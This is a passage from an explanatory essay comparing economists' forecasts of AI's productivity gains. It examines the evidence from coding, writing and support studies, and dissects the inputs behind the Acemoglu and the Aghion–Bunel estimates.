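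$$\frac{\tilde{y}}{y} = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how much a small increase in the earlier step raises final output. If 1 percent more code yields 0.5 percent more finished software, $\theta$ is 0.5. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

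An invented value of 0.5 for $\theta$ shows the difference this makes. Fixed weights, as in Hulten's theorem, correspond to $\sigma = 1$. Twice as much code then gives 41 percent more finished software, and ten times as much gives 216 percent more. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the gains are 21 and 26 percent, and no amount of code can push the gain above 26 percent. A forecaster who uses fixed weights for large savings will therefore overestimate the gain if human steps are hard to replace. The calculation holds human effort fixed, but programmers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

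The count of releases has its own weaknesses. Most developers issue none in a typical week, and Demirer and colleagues had to leave out those who had issued none before adopting AI. A release with many new features also counts the same as one with a single correction, so 30 percent could understate the gain. The researchers also examined four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet.

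### Pay and hours

Gains in output might also show up in pay or working hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) checked this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* using surveys that Statistics Denmark linked to official records of both. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect early, including teachers, accountants, software developers and office clerks. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

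Two years after ChatGPT's launch, earnings, hours and hourly wages showed no difference, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The same was true of people who used chatbots daily and of those who reported large benefits. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or dismiss people at a different rate from other workplaces.

An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3 percent. This is consistent with the writing experiment if such tasks take up 7.5 percent of the working week, or about three hours, since a 40 percent saving on them would then equal 3 percent of all working time.

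Output can rise while pay and hours stay the same, for example if employers keep the gain. Humlum and Vestergaard could not test for this because their company revenue data ended in 2022. Their pay records end in December 2024, before most programmers had AI agents. The study is good evidence that wages and hours in these jobs changed little because of chatbots in their first two years, but it is weak evidence about productivity.

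### How large gains become small ones

Review queues explain part of the shrinkage, and what people do with the time they save explains another part. In the Danish survey, 85 percent of chatbot users said they put it into other tasks at work, so the gain depends partly on how valuable those tasks are. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics. The median reported speedup was threefold, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the wording of the question.

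METR's explanation is that people shift towards tasks that AI makes faster. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in one hour instead of ten. That is a tenfold gain in speed, but the researcher would never have spent ten hours on the display, so its value may be no greater than that of an ordinary hour's work. The answers are also rough. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between belief and measurement in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

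The choice of tasks also affects the measured gains. Short experiments need tasks that fit into one sitting and are easy to grade, and these tend to suit a chatbot. METR's follow-up had the opposite bias, toward tasks that suited AI less.

Publication bias, the tendency of researchers and companies to publish striking results and shelve dull ones, raises the average published gain, especially among small studies. The standard error in the 2023 coding experiment was about 17 percentage points, so a result had to reach roughly 34 percent to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the true saving on some task were 20 percent, most experiments of that size would find nothing significant, and those that did would report a saving of roughly 34 percent or more. Nobody knows how many company trials have gone unpublished. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized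 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when other researchers test them on new data.

A result can also spread before anyone has checked it. In late 2024 an MIT doctoral student in economics posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials with AI. Newspapers covered it, and two well-known MIT economists praised it, including Acemoglu, whose own growth forecast is one of the lowest. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The company was anonymous and the data were confidential, so outsiders had little to check. The companies in the customer support study and in the study by He and colleagues are also anonymous,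 so agreement between independent studies is more valuable than the size of any single result.

### Why the 2023 results may be too low

The three original studies all predate agents. Demirer and colleagues found that agents increased commits by more than four times as much as autocomplete did. Releases rose by about 10 percent after autocomplete and by 30 percent with all the tools together. The effect on finished software thus tripled within about three years, even though most of the extra code never reached a release. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026.

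He and colleagues add a reason to be cautious about crediting the models alone. After three major model releases between September 2025 and February 2026, developers who used AI did not pull further ahead of those who did not. The test is weak, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and better models may have helped everyone through automatic reviewers.

People may also need time to learn to use AI. In the same company, pull requests rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with accumulated use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while the lightest gained nothing. Part of this gap is probably reverse causation, since productive developers write more code with any tool. Time alone did not help much, with an average gain of 32 percent after three months, 27 percent after six and 41 percent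 after nine.

Learning to use AI can conflict with learning the job. Imas describes an experiment in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without it, and finished only about two minutes sooner. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did much better than those who had it do the task for them. In the Argentine experiment, however, people who had used the assistant did no worse than others after it was taken away.

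The main reason to expect larger gains is that companies can reorganise around the bottleneck. The 26 percent limit in the example above applies only while people must do the later steps. If AI can both write and review code, the limit rises, and if it can do every step without supervision, the limit disappears. The company that He and colleagues studied had already moved far in that direction, with automatic reviews on about 84 percent of its pull requests by the end of the study. Counts of merged and reversed changes cannot show whether its software got better or worse as a result.

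## Acemoglu: 0.66 percent over ten years

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, made his estimate in the spring of that year, before almost any of this later evidence existed. He wrote partly in answer to larger forecasts such as Goldman Sachs's 7 percent rise in world GDP. If AI works by making existing tasks cheaper, he argued, then Hulten's theorem limits how much it can add, and the published experiments do not support a large number. His calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* is the four-factor chain:

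0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

In Acemoglu's calculation, AI could do or speed up 20 percent of work, and firms would find it profitable to use in 23 percent of that. Where they used it, AI would cut labour costs by 27 percent, and labour makes up 53.5 percent of costs. Multiplying these four figures gives total factor productivity (TFP) 0.66 percent higher after ten years than it would have been without AI. That is 0.066 percentage points a year, though Acemoglu reports 0.064.

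### The exposed share: 20 percent

Acemoglu started from GPT-4's ratings in the study by Eloundou and colleagues. Instead of their three-category scheme, he used a finer index in which GPT-4 judged whether AI could affect none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the activities in a task. The index allows for software that people had not yet built on top of language models.

Acemoglu then counted every task rated above half as fully exposed and the rest as not exposed, which left 4,089 exposed tasks out of roughly 19,000. He grouped the tasks into occupations, weighted each occupation by its total wages from 2019 to 2022, and got an average exposure of 20 percent.

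The cut-off distorts the total in both directions, because it leaves out a task in which AI could handle half the activities and counts a task rated at three quarters in full. Eloundou and colleagues gave software-dependent tasks half weight and got 31 to 35 percent, although they counted tasks and Acemoglu weighted them by pay.

### The profitable share: 23 percent

This is the weakest of the four inputs. It comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), in which Svanberg, Li and colleagues studied only computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 414 tasks in US businesses that such software might do, like checking products for damage, and surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate a replacement would have to be. They used the answers to estimate what a system that accurate would cost to build and run for five years, and compared that with five years of pay for the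 workers it would replace at each firm.

One example is a bakery with five bakers, who spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save $14,000 a year, but building a system costs about $1.8 million in engineering alone, and maintaining it costs another $243,000 a year, so the bakery would lose money by automating. Across the economy, vision tasks account for 1.6 percent of pay, and firms would gain by automating 23 percent of that, or 0.4 percent of all pay.

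Acemoglu applied the 23 percent to mostly language-related work that accounts for 20 percent of all pay. He conceded in a footnote that this was "not an innocuous step" and added that he had no other source for such an estimate.

Acemoglu also describes the 23 percent as the share firms could profitably automate within ten years. Svanberg and colleagues give it as the share worth automating "at today's costs" and expect it to rise. In their simulations, if system costs halve every year, machines are cheaper than workers for half of vision work by 2026. If costs fall by 10 percent a year, the share is still below half in 2042.

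The 23 percent also assumes that each firm builds its own system. If one system could serve the whole economy, Svanberg and colleagues find that automation would already be cost-effective for 88 percent of vision work. Replacing 23 with 88 in Acemoglu's calculation gives 2.5 percent instead of 0.66. Language models are much closer to the single-system case, since thousands of firms rent the same few models. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that vision systems will be shared this widely soon, because selling to many separate firms is slow and firms guard their data. They expect the economics to be similar for language, since firms will still need to train models on their own products, but they acknowledge that language models carry over between settings much better than vision models do. They left it to future work to measure how much language work needs no such training.

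This number and the next one also measure different things. Svanberg and colleagues consider only systems that replace a person at a task, while the writing and support experiments measured how much AI helped people who kept doing the work. A bakery that could never pay for a $1.8 million replacement could still give five people a chatbot at, say, $20 a month each, or $1,200 a year in total. We can therefore learn little about whether assistance pays from a test of whether replacement does. Assistance can be expensive, though. The software company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month per developer by April 2026.

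The MIT group behind the figure has since revised its method. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) assume that firms can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. They estimate that firms building their own systems would find it worth automating work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for vision tasks. Using 11 percent in Acemoglu's calculation would halve his result to about 0.32 percent. But Li and colleagues also expect the share to be "considerably larger" once language models are included, so the figure Acemoglu borrowed is probably too low for language.

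### The cost saving and the labour share

The 27 percent is the average of the writing and customer support results. Acemoglu left the coding study out of his main estimate because the coding task was narrow and because Copilot's developers had trained it extensively on that kind of code.

Acemoglu also ignored changes in quality, which were clearly positive in the writing study and too small to be statistically significant in the support study. Better documents have value, so on that count the 27 percent is probably too low.

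In another respect, the 0.66 percent estimate is too high. Acemoglu uses the price of AI only to decide which tasks are worth automating and never subtracts it from the saving. If labour costs fall by 27 percent and the AI costs 5 percent of the old wage bill, the firm saves 22 percent.

The labour share of 0.535 is an average across 14 industries, weighted by how much exposed work each one does, and is slightly below the economy-wide average of 0.576. Multiplying 0.27 by 0.535 gives a total cost saving of 14.4 percent, which is easily mistaken for the 14 percent in the customer support study. Acemoglu's summary for general readers in Fortune (2024) makes this confusion more likely, because he wrote that businesses get a productivity gain of about 14 percent from generative AI without mentioning that he had already scaled the figure down by the labour share.

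### His own variations

Acemoglu recalculated the result under several other assumptions:

| Version | Work affected | Total cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Coding study included | 4.6% | 19.3% | 0.89% |
| Vision systems get 10% cheaper each year | 6% | 14.4% | about 0.9% |
| Smaller savings on hard tasks | 4.6% | 11.5% | 0.53% |

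Acemoglu considers a 10 percent yearly fall in cost aggressive, because cheaper chips don't lower the cost of data and engineers. He does not combine the coding study with cheaper systems; combining the two would give about 1.2 percent.

Acemoglu considers the version in the last row the most reasonable. He calls a task easy to learn if success is plain to see and a simple rule connects the action to the result, as in boiling an egg. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard to learn because it has many possible causes and there is no large record of correct diagnoses to learn from. AI then has to imitate what doctors usually do, and Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as an average doctor, so the gains would be small.

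Acemoglu and a research assistant sorted the 4,089 exposed tasks into easy and hard by classifying the verbs in their descriptions ("compute" is easy, "advise" is hard) and the broader activities they belong to. They also sorted 500 tasks by hand and trained a statistical model to match those choices. Weighted by wages, 73 percent of exposed work was classified as easy. Acemoglu acknowledges that some of the results look odd. For example, the model gave a 67 percent chance that writing academic papers on climate is easy, which he thinks understates the difficulty.

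Acemoglu assumed a labour saving of 7 percent for the hard tasks. No experiment had measured this, so he halved the customer support result, reasoning that hard tasks are more difficult for AI than simple customer questions. AI slowed METR's experienced programmers in early 2025, which gives some support for a lower figure, but programmers in the 2025–26 trial probably worked faster with it. The discount was sensible for the tools of 2024 but may not hold for the full ten years.

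Acemoglu converts TFP to GDP in the usual way, dividing by labour's share, which is 0.57 for private business as a whole. GDP then rises by 1.16 percent over ten years, or 0.93 percent with the discount for hard tasks. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, the figures are 1.56 and 1.40 percent. These higher figures require all the extra investment to arrive within the ten years without raising the return that investors demand. His GDP estimates therefore range from 0.93 to 1.56 percent, or 0.09 to 0.16 percentage points a year.

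Some articles mix up the versions of Acemoglu's estimate. The first draft, from April 2024, gave 0.71 percent, or 0.55 percent with the discount for hard tasks. The National Bureau of Economic Research working paper issued that May already had 0.66 percent, and the journal version, published online in 2024 and in print in 2025, has 0.66 and 0.53 percent. Lichtenberg (2026) still quoted 0.55 percent in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* pairs a GDP gain of 1.1 to 1.6 percent, which seems to leave out the discount, with a productivity gain of about 0.05 percent a year, which seems to include it.

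### Wages and inequality

Acemoglu shows that AI can widen pay gaps even if it helps weaker workers most, as it did in the support and writing studies. Some economists had hoped, based on those findings, that AI would narrow the gaps. Suppose novices and experts both do routine work, and only experts do difficult work. AI makes everyone faster at the routine work, novices most of all. If customers do not want much more of it, fewer people are needed to do it. The experts move to difficult work full time, and some novices have to follow them. Experts have a bigger lead over novices in difficult work, and that lead now sets the difference in pay, so inequality rises.

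For actual numbers he used a model that he had built with the economist Pascual Restrepo to study automation between 1980 and 2016. It divides American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace, and traces how people who lose tasks compete for the tasks of others. For this step he treated all AI use as automation, although the studies behind his 27 percent are about assistance. The predicted changes in real wages over ten years are small:

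| Education | Share of pay affected by AI | Wage change | Wage change, hard tasks discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 3.2% | +1.6% | +1.3% |
| High school diploma | 4.6% | +1.1% | +0.8% |
| Some college | 4.9% | +1.4% | +1.1% |
| Bachelor's degree | 5.2% | +0.6% | +0.4% |
| Postgraduate degree | 4.1% | +1.0% | +0.8% |
| Average | 4.6% | +1.0% | +0.8% |

Acemoglu expects AI to add less to inequality than robots and earlier software did because it affects the groups much more evenly, but he finds no sign that it will reduce inequality. Outcomes vary a lot within the least educated groups, and women with little education, especially white women born in the United States, may see their real wages fall. He also expects GDP to grow faster than wages and capital's share of national income to rise by about 0.31 percentage points.

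These estimates have all the weaknesses of the 0.66 percent figure and some of their own. They rely on data about factory robots and office software to determine how displaced workers compete for other jobs, and Acemoglu warns that this may be quite different for AI. The method cannot establish a difference as small as half a percentage point between two groups over a decade.

### New products, science and reorganisation

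The calculation covers AI that takes over tasks and AI that helps people do them. Acemoglu names several other ways AI could raise productivity and explains why he leaves each one out.

The most important exclusions are new products and new kinds of work. Tyler Cowen, the economist who wrote the Marginal Revolution post about the draft, argues that much of AI's benefit will come from goods that nobody could buy before at any price, and that a model with a single good for the whole economy cannot capture it. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could matter more than making existing ones cheaper, as they did with electricity and the internet. He excludes them because they are hard to measure, because he thinks the industry is concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, and because good new tasks may depend on new laws and institutions. Cowen replies that none of this shows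 the gains will be small. Cowen is right that the exclusion depends on a view of what AI companies will do, so someone with a different view has no reason to accept it.

Acemoglu also estimates the effect of harmful new tasks. He cites an experiment in which students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram while others did, but would also pay $19 a month to have everyone they knew leave. He applies the ratio of the two, 0.36, to 2 percent of GDP, which is roughly what the big social media and search companies earn plus spending on cyberattacks and defences. By this calculation, AI could seem to add 2 percent to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent. He calls the exercise extremely preliminary and does not include it in the 0.66 percent. Most of the 2 percent is revenue that predates generative AI. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay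 on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he gives no reason to expect AI's harms to resemble those of social media, or to outweigh the good that new tasks do.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* also criticises him for leaving out AI that improves work machines already do, such as detecting credit card fraud. The essay compares this to electricity and cheap steel, which raised output largely by improving processes that were already mechanised. Acemoglu's reason for the omission is that generative AI affects different tasks from earlier automation. That would be a fair defence if his estimate covered only chatbots, but he says in a footnote that it applies to all of AI.

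In a single sentence on science, Acemoglu says he does not expect AI to bring large-scale scientific advances within ten years. Cowen replies that a ten-year figure would be misleading, even if literally correct, if the gains arrive in years ten to fifteen. He also asks whether better software engineering counts as new science or as ordinary productivity. The ten-year limit is easier to defend for TFP than for science itself, because a discovery adds to TFP only once firms produce something with it.

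Firms may also reorganise around AI, as the company with automatic code reviews did. Acemoglu counts this among the new tasks he leaves out, but he notes that with earlier digital technologies, firms spent years rebuilding their processes before they saw much benefit. One study he cites puts this delay at twenty years or more. In a ten-year forecast, reorganisation could therefore lower the figure as easily as raise it.

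Cowen adds that AI could drive the least productive firms out of business, with their customers moving to better ones. Hulten's theorem gives almost no weight to such moves because it assumes that competition has already put workers and machines where they are most useful. Where that assumption is false, the moves produce an extra gain that the formula leaves out.

These objections concern the estimate's scope and do little to undermine its arithmetic. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* concedes that Acemoglu's paper would be "pretty good" if its title mentioned only cost savings from automation. Because the title refers to the macroeconomics of AI, readers have mistaken a partial estimate for a complete one.

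### The frozen inputs and "no more than"

Acemoglu holds every input constant for ten years. The exposure ratings come from GPT-4 and the savings from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* suggests that few lists of exposed jobs drawn up in 2018 would have included graphic design or creative writing, which were near the top a few years later. The programming evidence also suggests that the inputs change over time, since the effect on finished software roughly tripled between the first coding assistants and today's agents.

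Acemoglu responds by pointing to adoption. Fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and small firms, which do much of the exposed work, tend to adopt it slowly. He therefore thinks 4.6 percent may be a big overestimate. Adoption has since grown quickly, although *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) still finds that most firms use AI little or not at all. Both sides can be right, because what AI can do has moved far beyond his inputs, while firms' use of it has moved less. He represents both with a single fixed number taken from the cost of image-recognition systems.

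The paper's summary gives the TFP gain as "no more than" 0.66 percent. Acemoglu calls this an upper bound because slow adoption, the cost of reorganising and hard tasks would all reduce it. But an upper bound has to use the highest plausible value of each input, and he used middling ones. Two of his own variations are near 0.9 percent. One statistical method in the customer support study produced gains as high as 29 percent, and using that figure alone would raise his estimate to 0.85 percent. The positive effects he left out could only add to these figures.

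In the body of the paper he is much more careful. He writes that accurate estimates of the two main quantities are "impossible", that readers should treat his numbers with "great caution", and that he cannot completely rule out AI transforming the whole economy. A figure such as 0.064 percent a year is more precise than those caveats justify. He reports no conflict of interest and had funding from the Hewlett Foundation, a charity. He has long argued publicly that the technology industry is developing the wrong kind of AI, and this is his main reason for leaving out new tasks.

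Acemoglu's formula can produce a larger number with other inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces the tenfold gap between his estimate and Aghion and Bunel's to their different inputs.

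## Aghion and Bunel: the same formula, ten times the gain

In June 2024, two months after Acemoglu's first draft, two French economists put other numbers into his formula. Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France chose higher values for three of the four inputs. Aghion and Bunel's main calculation is:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.0684

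TFP is then 6.8 percent higher after ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The first three numbers alone imply that the whole economy could do its old work with 12 percent less labour. That would save nearly five hours of a forty-hour week, compared with half an hour using Acemoglu's first three numbers.

The paper's formula ends in "x10", although converting a ten-year total to a yearly figure means dividing by ten. The digits are right because converting a fraction to a percentage multiplies it by 100, and dividing by ten years leaves a factor of ten. But a reader could easily mistake 0.0684, the ten-year total, for a yearly gain that the formula adds up over a decade.

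### The exposed share: 60 percent

Aghion and Bunel had three estimates of exposure to choose from. Two are based on ratings of individual tasks and are close: Acemoglu's 19.9 percent and the International Labour Organization's 18.5 percent for advanced countries. The third, from the International Monetary Fund, is about 60 percent for the United States and 68 percent for the United Kingdom. Aghion and Bunel used the 60 percent figure and didn't explain why they preferred it.

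The 60 percent measures something else, the share of American workers in "highly exposed" occupations. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) starts from an index that scores each occupation by how closely the abilities it needs, such as oral comprehension, relate to ten uses of AI, such as translation. It calls an occupation highly exposed if it scores above the median. Half of all occupations are therefore highly exposed by definition, and the 60 percent would not change if every score doubled. It is above 50 percent because so many Americans have professional and office jobs. In India, where far more people farm, the same method gives 26 percent.

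Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that such an index is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for how many workers are exposed. The 60 percent is a share of workers, and it counts all of a lawyer's hours, including those in court. But Aghion and Bunel describe it as a share of tasks and assume that the share of GDP is similar.

A better argument could lead to nearly the same number. When GPT-4 rated tasks for Eloundou and colleagues, it marked 56 percent as exposed if one includes software not yet built on top of language models. Companies will presumably build much of it over ten years. But the 40 percent saving used in the next steps would still not fit this broader set of tasks, because it comes mostly from tasks that researchers picked as suitable for a chatbot. A forecaster who counts more of the economy as exposed should expect a smaller average saving.

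### The profitable share: 50 percent

Aghion and Bunel object that Acemoglu's 23 percent, the share of image-recognition work that firms could profitably automate, reflects costs at one moment but stays fixed for ten years. They instead use simulations by Svanberg and colleagues in which the cost of vision systems falls. Computing had been getting about 22 percent cheaper each year, and at that rate the share reaches about 50 percent within ten years. Their high case, 80 percent, assumes that costs halve every year. They base this on the computing power of large language models, which had doubled every nine to ten months, but concede that such a doubling need not halve costs.

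Aghion and Bunel's reading of the curves is about right. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that machines would be cheaper than workers for half of vision work by 2026 if costs halved every year from 2022, a sixteenfold drop. If costs fell 22 percent a year, the same drop would take eleven years.

The curves describe the cost of a whole system, but the 22 percent applies only to computing. Systems also need engineers and data, and there is no reason to expect those to get cheaper at the same pace. Svanberg and colleagues had already assumed that computing gets 22 percent cheaper each year over a system's five-year life when they arrived at 23 percent. In their "bare-bones" case, with free data, free computing and a minimum of engineering, firms building their own systems would still automate only 49 percent, so cheaper computing alone cannot reach 50 percent in that model.

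The second objection, that vision is a poor guide to language, is stronger because firms can rent a chatbot instead of building a system, but Aghion and Bunel leave this objection out of the calculation. So 50 percent may well be a fair guess for generative AI, though the cost of computing does not establish it. Firms also may not use AI everywhere it would be profitable. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025, since revised), Acemoglu conceded in an October 2026 interview that AI agents had come sooner than he expected, but said firms were still slow to adopt AI in production.

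### The cost saving and the labour share

The 40 percent is an average of the three studies: 55.8 percent for coding, 40 for writing and 25 for customer support. Aghion and Bunel put back the coding study without answering Acemoglu's objection that its task was too narrow. They also raised the customer support figure from 14 to 25 percent because the gain seemed to grow as agents got used to the assistant.

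| Studies averaged | Support at 14% | Support at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and support | 27% | 32.5% |
| Writing, support and coding | 36.6% | 40.3% |

Putting the coding study back therefore matters more than the adjustment to the support result.

That adjustment is shaky. Aghion and Bunel describe 14 percent as the gain in the first month, followed by 25 percent in the second and 25 to 30 percent in the next three. But in the customer support study, 14 percent is the average over all the months in which agents had the assistant, which does not fit gains of 25 percent or more in four of the first five months. The 14 and 25 percent figures probably come from different statistical methods, which in that study gave estimates from 11 to 29 percent. Some learning is plausible, but much of the gap may come from the difference in method.

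The average also mixes output gains with time savings. Resolving 25 percent more issues per hour is only a 20 percent time saving. Converting everything to time savings lowers the average only slightly, to 38.6 percent. Using logarithms has a larger effect, raising the average to 0.52 and the result to 0.88 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel say they kept Acemoglu's 0.57 for labour's share of costs, but his published version uses 0.535. With 0.57, his other inputs give 0.71 percent, the total in his April 2024 draft, so the two papers differ on this input only because he revised it.

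### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The formula multiplies its inputs, so the gap between the two forecasts is the product of four ratios, which the MIT Stone Center sets out side by side. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, which gives a fair way to divide the gap among the inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
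| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.84% | 10.3 | 100% |

The experiments account for about a sixth of the gap. If Aghion and Bunel had used Acemoglu's 27 percent, they would still have got 0.46 points a year, seven times his figure. Four fifths of the gap comes from the exposed and profitable shares, which no experiment measured.

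Better experiments would not close the gap either. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reruns the formula with a much larger gain per task, based on trials with consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in AI models went with an 8 percent fall in the time a task took. The paper projects that people using AI will produce about 175 percent more on assisted tasks, averaged over the decade, which is equivalent to a time saving of 64 percent. Using that figure in Acemoglu's calculation, with nothing else changed, raises his ten-year gain from 0.66 to 1.6 percent, less than a quarter of what Aghion and Bunel got from the experiments of 2020 to 2023.

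### From 0.07 to 1.24

Aghion and Bunel also give a range for three of the inputs, and multiply all the low values and then all the high ones:

Low: 0.185 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0065, or 0.07 points a year

High: 0.68 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.124, or 1.24 points a year

The range is not a confidence interval, because nobody has attached a probability to either end. Reaching either end requires every input to be at its extreme at once. That would be very unlikely if the inputs varied independently, but they probably don't, since better AI would raise exposure, profitability and savings together. The ends are therefore less unlikely than they look. The true gain could also be above or below the range. The high case uses a British exposure figure and an American labour share but leaves out any effect on research, and the low case doesn't subtract the price of the AI.

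Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points a year their "median estimate", but it is not a median. It assumes a 40 percent saving, which is the top of their range, and 60 percent exposure, which is close to the top. Using the midpoint of each range gives 0.43 points a year.

Figures get distorted further when others cite them. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), a comparison for investors, lists Aghion and Bunel's paper at 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year and 2 to 6 percent in total. Neither range appears in the paper.

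### The MIT Stone Center calculator

The MIT Stone Center, an inequality research centre that Acemoglu co-directs, has put the formula online and lets readers change each input. They can start from either paper's values, or from those of Anton Korinek and co-authors, who define some of the inputs differently. For instance, someone who accepts everything in Aghion and Bunel except the 60 percent exposure figure can set it back to 20 percent and see the ten-year gain fall from 6.8 to 2.3 percent.

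Another dial sets the number of years. The calculator defines the annual rate as the constant rate that compounds to the total, and it warns that this rate does not continue afterwards. By that rule, 6.84 percent over ten years is 0.66 points a year, not 0.68. (It is pure coincidence that Acemoglu's ten-year total is also 0.66.)

The tool makes the disagreement easy to see, but it lets readers set each input independently, so they can pair a very broad measure of exposure with savings from a very narrow task. It also has no input for bottlenecks. It is most useful for finding out which input a forecast depends on.

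### Electricity and computers

The second method in Aghion and Bunel uses no AI experiment at all. It assumes that AI will do for productivity what earlier technologies did, and reads the size of the gain from history:

| Technology | Growth in output per hour before | During | Gain | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–32) | 1.3 points | 1.4% (1933–38) |
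| Computers in the US | 1.4% (1984–95) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 0.8 points | 1.0% (2008–17) |

Hence their forecast of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year over the next decade.

Aghion and Bunel explain the timing of AI's gains by comparing AI with the electrification of factories. Early electric factories kept the layout of water mills, with machines lined up beside one long rotating shaft that drove them all. Only in the 1910s, when each machine could have its own small motor, could firms arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line. This took about thirty years. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning gained ground, and conclude that the gains from AI are due about now. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in 2022 would put them around 2052, so the comparison is little help in predicting the next ten years unless the starting date is already agreed.

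The size of the gain is just as much a matter of choice. The method counts the whole acceleration as the effect of one technology, though Europe in the 1920s was also recovering from a war. The gains would be 1.7 and 1.2 points if measured against the slower years that followed. The method also uses only two technologies, both of which economists remember because they raised growth.

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, thinks even the lower parallel is too hopeful. He argues that AI automates something fundamentally different from what the personal computer and the internet did, and creates a bottleneck that they largely avoided. The queues of AI-written code waiting for human review look like an example. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask instead how long any gain would last. The light bulb raised growth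 only until everyone had one, while the dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects. In their scheme, it matters a great deal whether AI speeds up invention itself.

The two methods seem to support each other, but the historical figures are for labour productivity and the 0.68 is for TFP. In an interview with Partridge, *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion reveals the key to GDP growth*, Aghion called 0.68 slightly less than the effect of the digital wave. If firms invest to match, dividing 0.68 by the labour share of 0.57 gives about 1.2 points of labour productivity, 50% more than the digital wave's 0.8. Aghion and Bunel also note that their result is of the same order as the one from France's national AI commission, but this is a weak check because Aghion co-chaired the commission, as INSEAD Knowledge mentions.

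### A lower bound?

In their 2025 column *Philippe Aghion and colleagues see great potential for AI to boost productivity*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel call 0.68 points a year a lower bound because it leaves out AI's help in producing new ideas. Using the same formula, one Nobel laureate therefore calls 0.66 percent over a decade an upper bound, while another calls 6.8 percent a lower bound. Neither label is justified. Aghion and Bunel's own range goes down to 0.07 points a year, and their estimate ignores an obstacle mentioned in the column, the lack of competition among the companies that supply data and computing power.

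In 2024, Aghion and Bunel called the effect of new ideas difficult to quantify. By September 2026, Aghion was adding at least 0.4 points a year for it, which brought the total to about 1.08, according to Chen's (2026) report on his speech at a Shanghai conference for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Caixin's *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI’s Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion* (2026) reports that he also warned in the speech that market concentration could blunt the gains. His example was the American computer boom, when a few very successful firms grew quickly, fewer new ones entered from about 2000, and productivity growth then fell back. The 1.08 total includes no deduction for this effect.

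## Goldman Sachs and McKinsey: 7 percent of world GDP and trillions of dollars a year

Acemoglu was partly answering a forecast published a year earlier that used a quite different method. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (March 2023) that generative AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years and raise world GDP by 7 percent. Three months later the consultancy McKinsey valued the technology at trillions of dollars a year. People often quote both figures alongside the coding, writing and support studies, but neither firm calculated its figure from those studies.

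### Goldman Sachs: three groups of workers

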